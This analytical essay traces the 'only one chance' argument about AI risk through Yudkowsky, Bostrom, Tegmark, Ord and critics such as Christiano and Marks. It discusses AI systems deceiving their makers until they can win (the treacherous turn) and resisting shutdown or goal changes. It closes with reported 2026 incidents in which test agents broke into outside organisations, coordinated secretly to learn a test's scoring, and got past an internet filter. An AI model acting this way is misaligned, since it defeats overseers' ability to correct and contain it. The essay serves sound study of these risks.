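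Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. One chapter, on biases in how people judge large risks, describes how experience of small disasters can mislead people about big ones. Dams and levees prevent small floods, so people build on the flood plain, and a large flood that gets through does more damage than before. Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. This supports step 6 of the argument, the claim that lesser failures cannot teach enough, and it involves no adversary.

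The other chapter was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In a draft of it, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that few people would push a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but that someone might push it while confident that it did something else. He wrote that civil engineers can promise a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles because they choose a design they understand and add a safety margin, whereas alchemists could not explain why their chemicals should turn lead into gold. He feared that AI researchers would be equally vague about why their machine should be friendly.

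Yudkowsky also compared AI with hazards that scientists can measure. Nobody can look up the yearly rate of AI catastrophes, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes, or rule one out with a well-tested theory, as physicists tried to do for colliders. He thought this made AI more worrying. It does remove two good reasons for reassurance, but being unable to calculate a risk is not evidence that the risk is high.

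Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky retells a story about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well on photographs left out of its training, but the army found it useless. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may well be a legend, but such mistakes happen. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system trained to produce human smiles, which might seem friendly in a laboratory and later, with enough power, fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Such a system would not need to deceive anyone during the tests. It would fail because the tests differed from real use, and its power would make the failure terminal.

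### Only one chance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that "we will only get one chance" and gave a reason missing from his 2002 paragraph. An unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. That resistance would make the failure permanent even if some people survived.

Safe trials could also be misleading if the AI was an adversary. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or change it, and attacks once it is strong enough to win. In his example, a driverless truck crashes, a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators find that the machines made errors of judgement. Engineers build cleverer machines, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people conclude that cleverer machines are safer, and they apply that rule to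 a machine clever enough to cooperate until it can win.

The people in the story do everything the Comet investigators did, and their lessons hold in every case except the last. The story shows that a long record of successful correction could mislead people about a superintelligence, but not how likely this is, because Bostrom assumes that the machine has a goal its makers do not share and that they fail to notice it.

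In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark made a version of the argument that doesn't involve an adversary. People invented the fire extinguisher after accidents with fire, and they added seat belts and airbags to cars after many crashes. Tegmark argued that learning from accidents works while they are few and limited enough for a technology's benefits to outweigh the harm. Eventually, he argued, a technology becomes so powerful that the harm from a single accident could outweigh all its benefits, and people then have to prevent even the first accident. He applied this to nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as well as AI, and he called for being proactive instead of reactive, as Bostrom had in 2002.

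Tegmark's condition is easier to meet than Bostrom's, because an accident could do harm that outweighs all of a technology's benefits and still leave plenty of people alive to learn from it. They would learn only after too much harm, which is closer to what Häfele said about reactors than to Bostrom's claim that nobody could learn.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, kept the two parts of the case separate in *The Precipice* (2020). The first part rests on irreversibility. Ord wrote that people usually adjust their precautions to the damage they have already seen, and that this fails for existential risks of every kind, so they have to act in advance, sometimes at great cost and before they know whether the danger is real. In his discussion of AI, however, he relied on an adversary, a system that would resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals. He put the chance of an existential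 catastrophe from such AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, higher than for any other danger he considered. The argument from irreversibility could be right even if that estimate were far too high.

### The first critical try

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long online essay centered on the first critical try. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do most of the things people can.) He imagined that every time an AI system destroyed everything, people could go back four years and try again. He thought they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He wrote that most of the danger comes from not having those retries.

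Yudkowsky added that time would be limited. Computer chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so he expected that about two years after one developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. People would have to succeed on the first critical try and do so quickly. He thought either condition alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

He then gave reasons to expect safe trials to fall short. Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, and the training has to keep working once it is strong, but some problems may not appear until then. His example was a system that behaves well on purpose to deceive its programmers. If this problem is typical, with half of all problems appearing before it and half after, then half would first appear in systems that might already be deceiving their programmers. The essay assumes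 an adversarial system here, but its more general point, that a system may behave differently when it has new abilities and options, does not depend on that assumption.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran the same institute under a new name, wrote a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the development of AI into "before" and "after" the point when a system can kill everyone and resist attempts to change its goals. They argue that engineers have to do all their work before that point, but that it has to hold up afterward, when the system must never want to do either. The book compares the problem with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, of which only computer security normally involves an opponent. Its case combines the claims that failure is terminal, that the machine fights correction, and that it operates in conditions nobody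 could safely test. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop everyone from building a superintelligence.

### Why they adopted it

The texts record who read and worked with whom, but they are much less informative about what persuaded anyone.

One explanation is that the same small group of people wrote about both existential risk and AI. In his 2002 paragraph on superintelligence, Bostrom referred readers to a work by Yudkowsky from the previous year. Yudkowsky thanked both of the book's editors for comments on his AI chapter, and said that as of January 2006 he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. Tegmark had written with Bostrom about the risk from particle accelerators, and Ord worked at the institute that Bostrom ran at Oxford. The argument probably passed between them, but that is an inference, and these links don't show who gave it to whom. Yudkowsky may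 have influenced Bostrom as much as Bostrom influenced him.

Writers also use the argument to answer an obvious objection. Aeroplanes, steam engines and cars were all dangerous at first, and people made them safer by using them, so perhaps they could do the same with AI. Tegmark used the argument to answer this, since he began with fire and cars. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky draws a contrast with an engineer who can build another toaster when the first one has a flaw. These texts show that writers used the argument as a reply, but not that they adopted it for that reason. The reply succeeds only if an AI failure would be terminal and people cannot learn enough from weaker systems.

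A third explanation is that the argument supports acting before there is proof. Bostrom made this point about nanotechnology in 2002, Ord made it about existential risks in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to act on it. Again, this use of the argument is documented, but the motive is a guess. The writers may simply have found the argument convincing, though a sceptic might be suspicious that it suits people who lack proof. Its convenience doesn't make it wrong, and the suspicion would be fairer if no evidence could count against their view. Researchers can look for such evidence by checking whether methods that work on one AI system still work on a more capable one. Much of the disagreement about AI is now about how to interpret the results.

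### Learning nothing and learning enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) accused Yudkowsky of often conflating two claims. The first is that people have to get alignment (giving AI systems aims that people would endorse) right on the first critical try. The second is that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

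Christiano agreed with much of the rest. He thought that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, perhaps with no clear alarm beforehand. He also agreed that people normally solve technical problems by repeatedly failing and fixing what went wrong. But companies can probably build profitable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late.

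This led Christiano to a different conclusion, that irreversibility makes the problem much harder for institutions, which may press on regardless, but not so much harder for scientists. Researchers can study small examples of alignment failures and try to understand what happens inside existing systems. But they lack a crash that forces everyone to stop and fix the fault, as the Comet crashes did. If he is right, people could have the knowledge they need and still fail to use it.

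Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's point about problems that appear late. He expected developers to train AI systems continuously as the systems gradually improved, without one drastic jump from weak to strong. He thought researchers could study deception in advance and, if they solved it, go on to study the later problems. If they failed, they would not live to see those problems. On this view, deception's ability to hide other faults is a reason to work on it first, and does not make the whole task hopeless.

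Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability* was in part a reply to this kind of criticism. He says the question is whether people will learn enough from earlier AI systems, not whether they will learn anything. He argues that any safe experiment differs from the dangerous case in at least one important way, which is its safety. He imagines the philosophers of a Greek city choosing a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows that they are watching and that bigger people will punish him for misbehaving. Neither will be true when he rules the city, so the philosophers might learn a lot about his character and still choose a tyrant.

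A reader defending Yudkowsky illustrated the distinction with an example about rent. If Alice asks Bob whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent this month, he doesn't answer her by pointing out that selling paintings brings in money. The same distinction applies to testing an AI system. Suppose that a system has twenty hidden faults, any of which would be fatal, and that safe trials find each one independently with a probability of 90 per cent. On average the trials find eighteen, but the chance that they find all twenty is only 12 per cent. If the probability of finding each fault were 99 per cent, that chance would be 82 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it would be 98 per cent. Two people who both think highly of safe trials could therefore disagree completely about whether to go ahead.

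*AGI Ruin* only partly supports Christiano's charge. It says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so Yudkowsky did not deny that they could learn, but he thought almost none of this information was likely to help. One commenter who compared the texts concluded that Christiano had exaggerated mildly. Another, who thought that critics had misread Yudkowsky, said that the new essay would at least let people hold him to the weaker claim in future.

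Sam Marks, another AI researcher, complained in 2022 that talk of a first critical try "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". He thought that AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers some chances to correct the fault. When commenters argued over this remark four years later, Marks explained that he thought AI systems at each level of ability carry some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, but that people can reduce that chance by working with the weaker systems that come first. They can test ways of controlling these systems, strengthen the world's defences, and use the systems to help with the research. In his view, how much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

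Marks did not deny that there would be critical tries. He thought Yudkowsky had explained several ways preparation could fail but had seldom dealt with the best reasons for expecting it to work. The new essay did not change his mind, because it showed that people can prepare and still fail but not how often they will. He described the remaining disagreement as one about quantity, and other commenters agreed. One said the dispute had to be about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's historical examples could not settle this for AI. Another, drawing on research into forecasting, thought people can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who expects one future step to be unlike all the earlier ones needs to argue for it.

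There may also be several critical tries. One commenter pointed out that the term could refer to the first moment when AI systems could take over if they all conspired, to the handover of safety research to AI systems, or to the superintelligence those systems eventually build. Marks expected a limited number of rounds, ending in either a catastrophe or AI systems that could handle the problem from then on. Daniel Kokotajlo also expected several tries. After allowing for people's usual optimism, he thought they might have a two-in-three chance of passing one if it were the only difficulty. The chance of passing two independent tries at those odds would be four in nine. After adding the pressure of competition, secrecy between companies and poor understanding of how AI works, he put the chance of failure on the companies' current plans at 80 or 90 per cent. These figures are impressions rather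 than calculations, but they show that most of his pessimism comes from how people behave.

Both sides use bridges as an example. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that engineers don't need to build the same bridge a hundred times to know it is safe. It adds that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became far better than any human but never did anything else. A reader replied by citing the failed space probes in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The examples conflict less than either writer suggests. A bridge can work the first time because engineers understand the design, as Yudkowsky had written in 2006, and AlphaGo kept to the rules because its programmers allowed it to do nothing else. The post concedes that nobody can yet set such strict limits on a general AI system.

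### Resilience instead of restraint

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea of a single decisive try. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. Companies do not hand important decisions to a machine until it has proved reliable at less important ones. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would therefore fail early, while its mistakes were still small.

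Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning preparation to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They would rather strengthen defences against hacking and disease than restrict AI to a few trusted developers, because those few would become weak points whose failure could hurt everyone. Their argument is close to Wildavsky's case for resilience and is of equally little use against extinction. They are in effect betting that AI failures will remain survivable, and they think restrictions designed for a superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

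They discuss systems that behave well only until they gain power, and regard this as an engineering problem that developers can deal with during development and use. Bostrom challenges this view with his idea of the treacherous turn. If people give a machine more power each time it behaves well, a machine that wants power has a reason to behave well. Slow adoption helps only if people can detect such a machine in the meantime, or if the world can withstand it when they don't.

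### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies suffered serious but survivable failures. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

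All three requirements of trial and error were met: people survived, investigators worked out much of what had happened, and the companies could try again. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. Marks and Christiano would hope for this kind of outcome, since the agents revealed a dangerous tendency before they could do irreparable harm.

But the correction did not cover every route. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused much more of its work. Similarly, after its false alarm of 1979, NORAD fixed one fault but left another. In both cases people found the second fault and could correct it too.

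The companies' responses are weaker evidence about a system that could win. According to its own report, OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the July attack, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier. The delay did not matter much, because the agents could not have used those days to make themselves impossible to stop. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that could, and that might do nothing suspicious beforehand because they would know they could not yet win.
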